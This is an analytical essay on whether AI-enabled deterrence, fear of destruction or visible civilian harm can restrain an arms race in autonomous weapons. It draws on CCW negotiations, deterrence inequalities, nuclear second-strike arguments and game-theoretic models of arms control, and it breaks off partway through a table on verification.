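# Can deterrence and visible destruction restrain an arms race in autonomous weapons?

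## The question and the terms it depends on

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Landmines are an old and crude example. Newer systems combine sensors, software and often artificial intelligence (AI), and range from ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles to drones that search an area for something to strike. States are already developing and using such weapons, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) notes, and there are reports of their use in the war in Ukraine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, states in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that an arms race in AI and other military technologies is under way.

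Much of the public debate about autonomous weapons concerns law and ethics, specifically whether a sensor-triggered strike can comply with the rules protecting civilians, and who is responsible when it does not. Another debate is about what might restrain the arms race. Some strategists and companies expect AI-enabled forces to keep the peace by deterrence, as many people believe nuclear weapons have done. Palantir, a US maker of military software, speaks of a new era of deterrence. Others expect states to limit autonomous weapons once they see the destruction these weapons cause.

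A government's best course depends on which view is right. If AI-enabled forces prevent war, building them quickly protects people and a treaty might do damage. If visible destruction reliably brings limits, governments can wait for it. If neither is true, governments have to set limits before the weapons spread. The ICRC takes this last view in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which warns that the risks will be far harder to contain after wide deployment. The main forum for such limits is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons by consensus. In November 2026 its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short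 of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile", for example the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

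None of this requires AI. A pressure plate can trigger a mine, just as image recognition can trigger a drone's attack. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) says in *What are LAWS?* that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can either run through pre-set actions based on fixed parameters or use AI to derive their behaviour from data.

The US Defense Department's definition is close to the ICRC's. It expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The department calls weapons "semi-autonomous" if they are meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A supervised weapon therefore still counts as autonomous unless a human chooses its targets. The table applies that test to some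 common systems.

| System | What a person chooses | What sensors and software settle | Autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile that locks on to a chosen target | The target | The path to it | No (semi-autonomous in US terms) |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Where and when to lay it | Which vehicle sets it off | Yes, without any AI |
| Close-in gun defending a ship | When to switch it on, and whether to break off | Which incoming missile to shoot | Yes, usually under supervision |
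| Loitering munition with an operator | The target, while the munition circles | Parts of the flight | No |
| Loitering munition or drone that searches alone | The area, the time and the kind of target | Which object to strike | Yes |
| Software that proposes targets to staff | Whether to attack each one | Which candidates to put forward | No (a decision-support system) |

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that waits over an area until either an operator or its own sensors find a target. Loitering munitions date from the 1980s, according to UNODA, so autonomy in weapons predates modern AI.

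Decision-support software, in the bottom row of the table, can greatly speed up a bombing campaign, and much of the discussion of AI and deterrence is about this kind of software. But a person still approves each attack, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it. If staff approve each proposal in a few seconds, the software differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon, although the legal difference remains.

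Most autonomous weapons in service today fire at missiles, radars or warships, generally where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC sees this changing as militaries bring AI into targeting, develop swarms, and use autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more situations.

States first agreed on a common description of lethal autonomous weapon systems on 4 September 2026, when a CCW expert group adopted a report by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the key paragraph, which covers any combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect while no human operator intervenes. According to a UN transcript, the group's Dutch chair explained before adoption that the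 description applies to what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. The chair also said that people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they have picked out a particular enemy formation, but that a system falls within the description if they have specified only a class of objects and the system finds the members of that class for itself.

Sari thinks the wording leaves much open. In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, one node may detect a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and these roles can change between engagements. Nobody can then say in advance which combination of parts makes up "the weapon". The chair called the paragraph a working characterization, and UNODA still states that no commonly agreed definition exists. The term is also unsettled in national policy. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need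 an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what it means. The definitions do share the idea that the machine, not a person, picks the particular target, and that is enough for questions of strategy.

### Deterrence and what it requires

Deterrence means discouraging an act by persuading others that it isn't worth attempting. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm in retaliation, as when a state promises to destroy an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a coastal state lines its shores with enough missiles and mines to sink an invasion fleet. AI-enabled deterrence discourages attack with military forces whose speed, accuracy or numbers depend on AI, and it can work through punishment or denial.

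A simple model from rational deterrence theory shows how the two routes relate. A potential attacker holds back if

p × C > q × B

where p is the probability that the defender carries out its threat, C the cost to the attacker if it does, q the probability that the attack succeeds, and B the benefit of success. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the attacker, who puts the chance of it at 80 per cent. The right-hand side is 80. The defender threatens damage worth 400, but the attacker thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the defender will go through with it. The left-hand side is 40, and the attack goes ahead. The defender can now do one of two things. It can make the threat more believable: at 25 per cent the left side rises to 100 and deterrence holds. Or it can leave the threat alone and build defences that cut the attacker's chance of success to 30 per cent, which brings the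 right side down to 30. Punishment works on the left of the inequality and denial on the right.

The model treats each state as a single rational decision-maker, which real governments are not. But it does show that every quantity in it is the attacker's estimate, so a strong defence will not deter an attacker who underestimates it.

The p in the model is credibility, the degree to which the other side believes that the defender can and will act. A threat to answer a border skirmish with nuclear war has little credibility, even though the war would be terrible. For punishment to be possible, some of the defender's forces must also survive the attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The standard example is a missile submarine that an enemy cannot find.

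A closely related term is crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Two air forces that keep all their bombers on a few open runways lack it, because whichever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. They might deter each other for years and then end up at war during a short crisis. Autonomous weapons raise this worry in particular, and a UN General Assembly resolution on them lists escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns.

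### Arms races and arms control

A state's rivals also see the weapons it builds for deterrence. This can create a security dilemma, in which arms that one state acquires for defence make others less safe and lead them to arm. For example, if a state buys interceptors to protect its cities, its neighbour may find that its own missiles no longer deter anyone, and build more of them. An arms race occurs when rivals build up or improve their weapons in response to each other, as the US and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads, bombers and missiles during the Cold War.

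Arms control, in the broad sense, is any agreed or tacit limit on developing, holding or using a weapon. The CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons is an agreed limit. A limit is tacit when, for example, two armies each refrain from using poison gas as long as the other does. Limits on use differ from limits on possession, because an army can keep a weapon for decades, train with it and improve it without ever using it in war.

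"Restraint" may therefore mean any of three outcomes: states do not attack each other, states do not use a particular weapon, or states do not build it. Only the third ends an arms race, though a state may stop building for reasons that have little to do with restraint, such as cost.

### Three claims

Optimism about autonomous weapons usually rests on one of three claims. They tend to travel together, but they need different evidence.

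The deterrence claim is that AI-enabled forces discourage attack. This is hard to test because it requires identifying wars that such forces prevented, and the absence of a war may mean only that nobody wanted to attack.

The fear claim is that fear of the destruction keeps states from using autonomous weapons, or from building them at all. Fear can prevent use without preventing building. During the Second World War both the Allies and Germany held poison gas, and some historians credit fear of retaliation for keeping them from using it against each other on a large scale. If so, fear restrained the use of gas, but it did not make either side give up its stockpiles, and it did not prevent the war.

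The visible-harm claim holds that states will agree to limit a weapon once people have seen what it does. Visible harm is not necessary for agreement. The ICRC points out that the ban on blinding lasers came before their use was widespread. Landmines fit the claim better, since their effects on civilians moved many states from partial restrictions to a full ban on anti-personnel mines. It is harder to establish whether visible harm is sufficient, or even makes agreement much more likely, because that requires counting the weapons that states kept using despite their visible harm.

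An imaginary case shows how the deterrence claim could be true while the others are false. Two hostile neighbours each field thousands of autonomous drones. Neither invades, because each can see that an invasion would fail. But both add more drones every year for fear of falling behind, and both send some to opposing sides in a civil war abroad, where they don't fear retaliation. The drones kill civilians there, and people around the world see the footage, but neither government signs an agreement to limit them. Deterrence has kept peace on the shared border without stopping the arms race, so that peace is not evidence that the weapons are under control.

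### Visible to whom?

Both deterrence and the hope of limits depend on something being visible, but they mean different things by it.

Deterrence requires a capability that the rival can see. A secret drone force does not change the rival's estimate of whether an attack would succeed. Arms control by treaty also requires visible capability, because a state that cannot check on its rival risks disarming alone. Autonomy is hard to see. The same drone may fly under remote control one day and, after a software update, find its own targets the next, with no visible change to the airframe. The September 2026 text defines the category by what a system is capable of, which is what an outside observer has most trouble seeing, especially in networks whose parts swap roles. Owners also want rivals to see enough to be afraid, but not enough to work out countermeasures.

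The observers who matter for the visible-harm claim are the public and the officials accountable to them. Visible harm is sudden damage that they can see and trace to the weapon that caused it. Gradual harm builds up slowly, is hard to perceive, or is hard to trace to a cause.

A nuclear missile on parade is a highly visible capability that has harmed no one. By contrast, when a drone hits a block of flats, anyone with a phone can see the damage within minutes, but the footage does not show whether a pilot or software chose the building. The harm is sudden and public, but it fails the last part of the test because people cannot trace it to autonomy. They may instead be angry at the attacking state, or at drones in general.

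Some harms may produce nothing that anyone could film. The ICRC describes a recent loosening of the constraints on where militaries can use autonomous weapons and what they can target. If that continues, human control over the use of force could shrink a little with each new system and each new set of orders, without any single event that would make the loss visible to the public.

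## Whether autonomous weapons can deter an attack

In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief* on X. Its 22 points are drawn from a book by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. In the twelfth point, Palantir says that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that deterrence "built on A.I." will replace it. The company also argues that hard power in this century will rest on software, and that American power has kept the great powers from fighting each other for nearly a century. Because adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, Palantir argues, what matters is who builds them and why.

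Palantir has a commercial interest in this argument. It took on Project Maven, a US military AI contract, after Google declined to renew it in 2018 following employee protests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). That doesn't make the claim wrong, but Palantir also doesn't explain in the post how AI would deter anyone. DW took Palantir to mean that AI systems will replace nuclear weapons as the means of deterrence. A more modest reading is that they will add a strong conventional deterrent alongside the nuclear one.

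A deterrent threat requires capability and credibility. The defender also has to communicate what it will do and what would trigger it, and give the rival some assurance that it will be left alone if it holds back. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose Cold War books shaped deterrence theory, stressed this assurance because someone who expects to be shot whether or not they take another step has no reason to stop.

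### Denying an invader success

Autonomous weapons look most useful for denial. An invader has to concentrate ships, vehicles and troops in a few places, where they make large and expensive targets. A defender with thousands of cheap drones can attack them there and accept losing most of the drones. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, explain that swarms are hard to stop because they can attack from many directions at once and keep working after losses. In October 2016 the US Defense Department demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, small enough for fighter jets to release in flight. A drone that picks its own targets also needs no pilot of its own and no radio link, which an enemy could jam. These advantages lower q, the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, in the inequality p × C > q × B.

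But Altmann and Sauer, who both belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control, think the same qualities favour attackers. Swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to defend against, which gives a state a strong incentive to strike first. The threat to a rival depends heavily on range. Drones that can fly only 20 kilometres from the defender's own beaches threaten little besides a landing force. Long-range drones, or short-range ones that a larger aircraft carries close to the target, also threaten the rival's bases and capital, and the rival will plan for attacks on them.

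Countermeasures also make deterrence uncertain. Militaries are developing lasers, microwave weapons and jammers against drones, and even nets can work. If the drones in a force share software, a flaw in one drone's target recognition is present in all of them. An attacker who finds such a flaw will keep it secret. The defender will still believe it has a deterrent, but the attacker's private estimate of q will have gone back up.

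### Threats that put no soldiers at risk

Democracies in particular hesitate to act when their own troops may die. Sending machines avoids that risk, so a rival may find a threat to send them easier to believe. Greater credibility raises p in the model.

The same saving can make the threat less credible. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, draws on the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between two ways of showing resolve. Leaders can tie their hands by staking their reputation on a response, or sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a deployment abroad. In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin. The brigade strengthened the city's garrison, but its main value was that a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for Washington to stay out. A thousand drones in the same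 place might fight better, but their destruction would not create the same pressure to go to war. A defender that replaces troops with machines may therefore be better able to repel an attack, but its threat to escalate may be less believable.

Autonomous weapons that make it easier for a government to carry out a deterrent threat also make it easier to carry out an aggressive one or start a war. Sacks expects these weapons to lower the political barriers to escalation, and *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) suggests that states may fight more readily if machines do most of the fighting.

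### Handing the decision to a machine

Schelling argued that a state can strengthen its position by giving up choices. Suppose a country would rather lose a small island than fight a major war over it. Its threat to fight is weak, because everyone expects it to back down when the invasion fleet arrives. If it has already handed the decision to a machine that will fire on any ship crossing a certain line, it can no longer back down, and the attacker has the last chance to avoid the war.

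Sacks, an officer in the US Marine Corps Reserve, considers a case in which a country sets up a naval blockade with autonomous weapons and announces that they will attack anything that comes too close. The result depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the other side knows it.

| | The rival believes the weapons will work as announced | The rival is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **They work predictably** | Tripwire: both sides know what crossing the line will bring | One-sided uncertainty: the rival may test a line that is real |
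| **They do not** | Bluff: deterrence lasts until the rival learns the truth | Brinkmanship: neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable of these and recommends that states test their weapons openly so that rivals can see them work. The United States and China instead keep much of their development secret because each fears the other will copy its weapons or find ways to counter them.

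A commitment works if the other side can see that it's real and hard to undo. A commitment to let weapons act autonomously is hard to see and easy to undo. Altmann and Sauer observe that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a single checkbox on an operator's screen. The attacker knows that a commander who ticks the box to make a threat can untick it when the attack comes.

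The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, may have reassured Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow an attack, but it could not help deter anyone who did not know about it. Some accounts describe a system that would have launched missiles automatically if it determined that the leadership was dead. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), most accounts describe one that would have contacted the General Staff after detecting an attack and, if no answer came, passed launch authority to local commanders. People still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

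Leaders also dislike this kind of commitment. Horowitz points out that they usually try to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, especially with nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Unpredictable weapons might deter in a different way, by raising the risk of a war that neither side wants. Schelling called it brinkmanship when each side raises this shared risk until one gives way. In the Cold War the risk came from human tempers and third parties, and autonomous weapons add their code as another source. Sacks allows that an attacker might hold back because it cannot tell what a weapon will do. The owner often cannot tell either, since testing covers only some of the situations that come up in war.

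### Assurance and accidental attacks

That unpredictability matters for assurance too. The inequality p × C > q × B assumes that a state that holds back suffers nothing. Let e be the chance that the defender's weapons attack it anyway, by mistake or by design. Holding back now has an expected cost of e × C, and deterrence requires

(p − e) × C > q × B

In the earlier example, deterrence held because the rival saw a 25 per cent chance of losing 400 if it attacked, an expected loss of 100 against a gain of 80. If the rival also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the weapons will hit it even if it does not attack, attacking adds only 60 to its expected loss. Attacking then becomes the better choice, even though the defender's strength and resolve have not changed.

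Autonomous weapons could raise e in several ways. A blockade that fires on anything within a fixed distance will also fire on a drifting ship that has lost its engines. Sacks describes a Chinese concept called "latent warfare", in which a military places autonomous weapons near an enemy's forces or critical infrastructure before a conflict and leaves them ready to activate. A state that discovered such weapons near its ports would not feel that its restraint had made it safer.

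### Fighting at machine speed

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, published *When Speed Kills* in 2019. The paper, the subject of a talk described in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, examines how two features of autonomous weapons affect deterrence: they can act faster than people, and they reduce human control over choices in battle. Militaries want the speed because it may win battles, but it can also make a state lose faster, as Horowitz said in remarks summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*.

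Fear of a quick defeat weakens crisis stability. Suppose a state would lose 40 in a war if it struck first but 100 if its rival did, because the opening salvo destroys most of the victim's drones. A state that wants peace still does better by striking once it puts the chance of an imminent attack above 40 per cent. If its losses from being struck first were only 50, it would wait until the chance passed 80 per cent. Faster weapons lower this threshold and leave less time to find out whether an attack is coming.

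Altmann and Sauer describe how deterrence could fail without anyone choosing war. Two rivals station swarms close together during a crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, and may lose its drones if it doesn't use them. One program misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and evades or fires, and the other side's program reacts. No one can test how the two programs will interact, because neither side has access to the other's software.

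Their evidence that programs can interact in this way comes from commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed automated trading played an essential part in a sudden collapse of US share prices, until circuit breakers suspended that trading. Two hostile militaries have no shared authority that can impose such a pause on both of them, as exchanges do. In the Cold War, there was time to check false alarms because a missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

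The scenario is plausible. These examples show that such loops can occur, but not how often military systems would enter them. Commanders who fear a runaway exchange can keep the swarms apart or require a person to approve the first shot, but it is unclear whether they would accept the delay. Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, but conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

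Speed and numbers can also improve stability. Horowitz notes that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Thousands of small drones spread across a country are harder to destroy in one attack than a few squadrons on open runways, so their owner has less reason to use them early. Altmann and Sauer do not expect these feedback loops where only one side has autonomous weapons.

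### Destruction on a nuclear scale

To replace nuclear deterrence, AI has to threaten something leaders fear as much as losing their cities. Autonomy adds no explosive power. Altmann and Sauer put the payload of a small drone at a few hundred grams at most. It would take more than 300 million drones with 300-gram payloads to match the energy of one 100-kiloton warhead.

Comparing explosive energy overstates a nuclear warhead's advantage over armed drones, because a guided charge wastes much less energy than a nuclear blast. Even so, killing a million people one at a time would take at least a million successful strikes. Getting the drones within range would take far longer than the half hour a land-based missile needs to fly between the United States and Russia. To count as a second-strike capability, the drones and whatever carried them would also have to survive the enemy's first attack.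 Large autonomous aircraft can carry more, but a few hundred conventional bombs still cannot do as much damage in an afternoon as a single nuclear missile submarine can.

Altmann and Sauer expect small drones to provide new ways to kill political and military leaders and strike sensitive installations. A leader may fear assassination more than the loss of an army. But a leader who expects to be assassinated in the first minutes of a war has a reason to strike first, or to authorize subordinates in advance to retaliate.

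A country can't punish an attacker it can't identify, so even a severe threat does little to deter one who expects to stay anonymous. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that AI could make attacks very hard to trace, for instance through sophisticated cyberattacks or disinformation about who was responsible.

A state could put a nuclear warhead on an autonomous vehicle, but the warhead would then be the deterrent. Russia, for example, says it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself, though experts dispute how close it is to deployment.

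### Why nuclear arsenals limit an AI lead

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will last. They argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that a country far ahead in AI can still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. They follow Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run a greater risk. For example, the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on matters that Russia considers vital.

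An AI lead could remove this limit only by defeating the rival's second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways to do so: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry its order to launch, or shoot down its missiles.

To destroy all the weapons, an attacker must find the submarines. Seawater blocks radar, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender can respond with jamming and decoys, some as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which can hide under netting and bridges.

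The attacker has to find and destroy every submarine. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole attack, because a full test would look like the start of a war.

The other two routes have similar problems. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the hardest threat to assess, but expects it to delay retaliation more than prevent it. In missile defence, decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a US proposal to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that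 might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Strategists disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. A strike that destroyed 98 per cent of 300 warheads would leave six. Most academics think the prospect of losing even a few cities is enough to deter an attacker, so the extra accuracy would give it no advantage. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders believe that, AI could make nuclear threats more credible long before it could destroy an opponent's entire arsenal.

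### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacles to a first strike are mainly financial. The key quantity is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but only for the leading country. That country could then afford radar and laser satellites that look for submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise missiles with smaller warheads might reduce the death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands,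 which would weaken the moral barrier to using them.

A tenfold saving would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same cost as the missile. Pimpale's example of a winning ratio has interceptors at $100,000, which would require a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. According to the accounts of the two rocket companies Pimpale cites, research and overheads make up between about half and 70 per cent of their spending. If AI reduced those to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from making the hardware more cheaply. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

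Pimpale's argument is strongest where AI progress is fast. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the outcome depends on whether an attacker can turn AI progress into military advantage faster than the defender can adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. A defender can see a new satellite network during the years it takes to build, but might not see a sudden improvement in the software that analyzes existing intelligence, and so would not know it had anything to fix. Even then, the attacking leader would have to trust the software to have found every one of the defender's weapons, and would be risking the whole country if it had missed any.

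### Confidence in retaliation and in machines

A nuclear-armed state can become more dangerous just by fearing that it might lose its second-strike capability. Horowitz argues in a 2026 article that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in risky ways, such as taking people out of early warning. A secure state has little to gain from extra speed and much to lose from an error, but a state that fears a disarming attack may accept that risk to make sure it can fire in time. This could explain why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear delivery systems while senior US officials have been wary of them. It also suggests that North Korea or Pakistan may be more tempted by automation.

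Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test the argument, and other explanations are possible. Autocrats who distrust their officers, for example, might automate to make sure their orders are obeyed. If the argument is right, though, it creates a problem for the deterrence Karp and Zamiska have in mind. An American AI lead that put Russian or Chinese missiles at risk would give those governments a reason to automate their launch systems. Winter-Levy expects them to spread out their launchers, build more warheads and give lower-ranking officers authority to fire. These steps would protect their ability to retaliate, but they would also fuel an arms race and make accidents more likely.

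Horowitz also expects the danger to change as people gain experience with AI. In the early years of a technology, people expect more of it than it can do, and users trust it too much. Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An early-warning program would be especially prone to mistakes that its users might not catch, because there are no past nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulated ones.

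Accidents and disappointments then produce the opposite error, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. The technology keeps improving but people refuse to rely on it, as Union generals in the American Civil War stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. A military that distrusts its software might ignore a program that could correctly identify a false alarm. With enough experience, trust should match performance, though Horowitz's three stages are a conceptual model and some technologies skip the early ones.

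A little distrust may be useful even then. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. An officer whose system was much better, and had been right for years, would find that harder to do.

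## When fear of destruction stops states from arming

A government can fear what autonomous weapons would do in a war and still build them, because it also fears facing them without its own. A simple game between two states shows when fear of destruction leads to restraint and what else restraint requires.

Each state either arms with autonomous weapons or abstains. A state does best by arming alone, which gives it a military advantage worth 4. If both abstain, each gets 3, since both save money and neither faces a new threat. If both arm, each gets 2, since it has paid for weapons that the other's weapons offset. A state that abstains while its rival arms gets 1. The table lists the state's own payoff first and its rival's second.

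| | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, because 4 is better than 3 if the rival doesn't arm, and 2 is better than 1 if it does. So both arm and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

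### Adding the fear of disaster

Now suppose that once both sides have the weapons, a disaster could happen, such as a war that starts when two swarms react to each other. Let L be the expected loss, which is the probability of the disaster times the damage it would do. If the probability is 10 per cent and the damage is 15, L is 1.5, which reduces the value of mutual arming to each state from 2 to 0.5.

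A state that expects its rival to arm now does better by abstaining, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. This is true whenever L exceeds 1. But a state that expects its rival to abstain still does better by arming, which gives it 4 instead of 3, because the disaster can happen only if both sides are armed. Mutual restraint is therefore unstable, and the stable outcomes are the two in which only one state arms. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

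Each state would rather be the only one armed, so each has a reason to arm first and to convince the other that it will never back down. Fear of disaster could therefore speed up the early part of an arms race. If neither state backs down, both end up with the outcome they wanted least.

The game has one more equilibrium, in which neither state can predict the other and each arms with probability 1/L. If L is 1.5, each state arms two-thirds of the time, so both are armed 44 per cent of the time and both abstain 11 per cent of the time. If L is 10, both are armed 1 per cent of the time and both abstain 81 per cent of the time. Greater fear makes arming less likely, but a state that felt sure its rival would abstain would still arm.

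Fear by itself would stop states from arming if the weapons threatened their owner just as much when nobody else had them. The payoff for arming alone would then also fall by L, and abstaining would always be better. Autonomous weapons may well malfunction and kill their owner's troops, but a government that worries about this can restrict where it uses them and still keep thousands in storage.

### Adding detection and a penalty

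Suppose a state that arms alone has a probability q of being detected by its rival, and suffers a penalty S if it is. Arming alone is now worth 4 − qS. If qS exceeds 1, this is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to abstain will abstain too. If S is 2, the probability of detection must be above 50 per cent for restraint to be the better choice. At 60 per cent, arming alone is worth 2.8.

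| | Detection and penalty weak (qS below 1) | Detection and penalty strong (qS above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Little fear (L below 1)** | Both arm | Both abstain or both arm, depending on what each expects |
| **Much fear (L above 1)** | One arms and the other does not | Both abstain |

When L is 1.5 and qS is 1.2, a state is better off abstaining whether or not its rival arms, because fear of destruction deters it from matching an armed rival and the risk of detection deters it from exploiting an unarmed one.

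The obvious penalty is for the rival to arm in response, which lowers the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2 and so amounts to an S of 2. But if L is 1.5, the rival gets only 0.5 by arming and 1 by staying unarmed, so the cheater may guess that the rival won't carry out the threat. States that are very afraid of mutual arming therefore need some other penalty, such as sanctions.

False accusations matter too. If an innocent state has a chance f of being penalised anyway, restraint requires

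(q − f) × S > 1

If S is 2, q is 60 per cent and f is 20 per cent, the left side is 0.8 and restraint fails. As with deterrence, a state has to believe that holding back will spare it from destruction.

The speed of detection matters as much as its probability. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a similar two-player model of agreements on AI development. In the model, mutual restraint is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning the race that follows. Quick detection keeps that chance close to 50 per cent. But the result depends heavily on how much states value winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

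These models leave out a lot. Real states arm by degrees, face several rivals at once and meet the same choice year after year. They must also agree on terms before anyone can cheat. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that each wants the best terms for itself. Domestic politics can help or hinder a deal. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, describes how uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to an agreement. L and q are also each government's own estimates, so two governments looking at the same weapon may believe they are playing different games.

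### Why some weapons are easier to check than others

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes much of the difference in how well states can monitor each other's weapons to two features of the technology.

One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. Battleships were easy to distinguish because they had heavy armour and huge guns that no cargo ship carried, but the same fermenter can make vaccines or germ weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart.

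The other feature is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines what else an inspector will see. Nuclear plants stand apart from most other military and industrial activity, so a visit to one gives away little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't secretly building armed drones could also learn trade secrets about its power systems and find out how many military drones the country could make in a war.

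Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 weapons technologies. Some changed character over time, so they split the history into 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970; early satellites | Agreements, with few technical obstacles |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with close inspection or a narrow scope |
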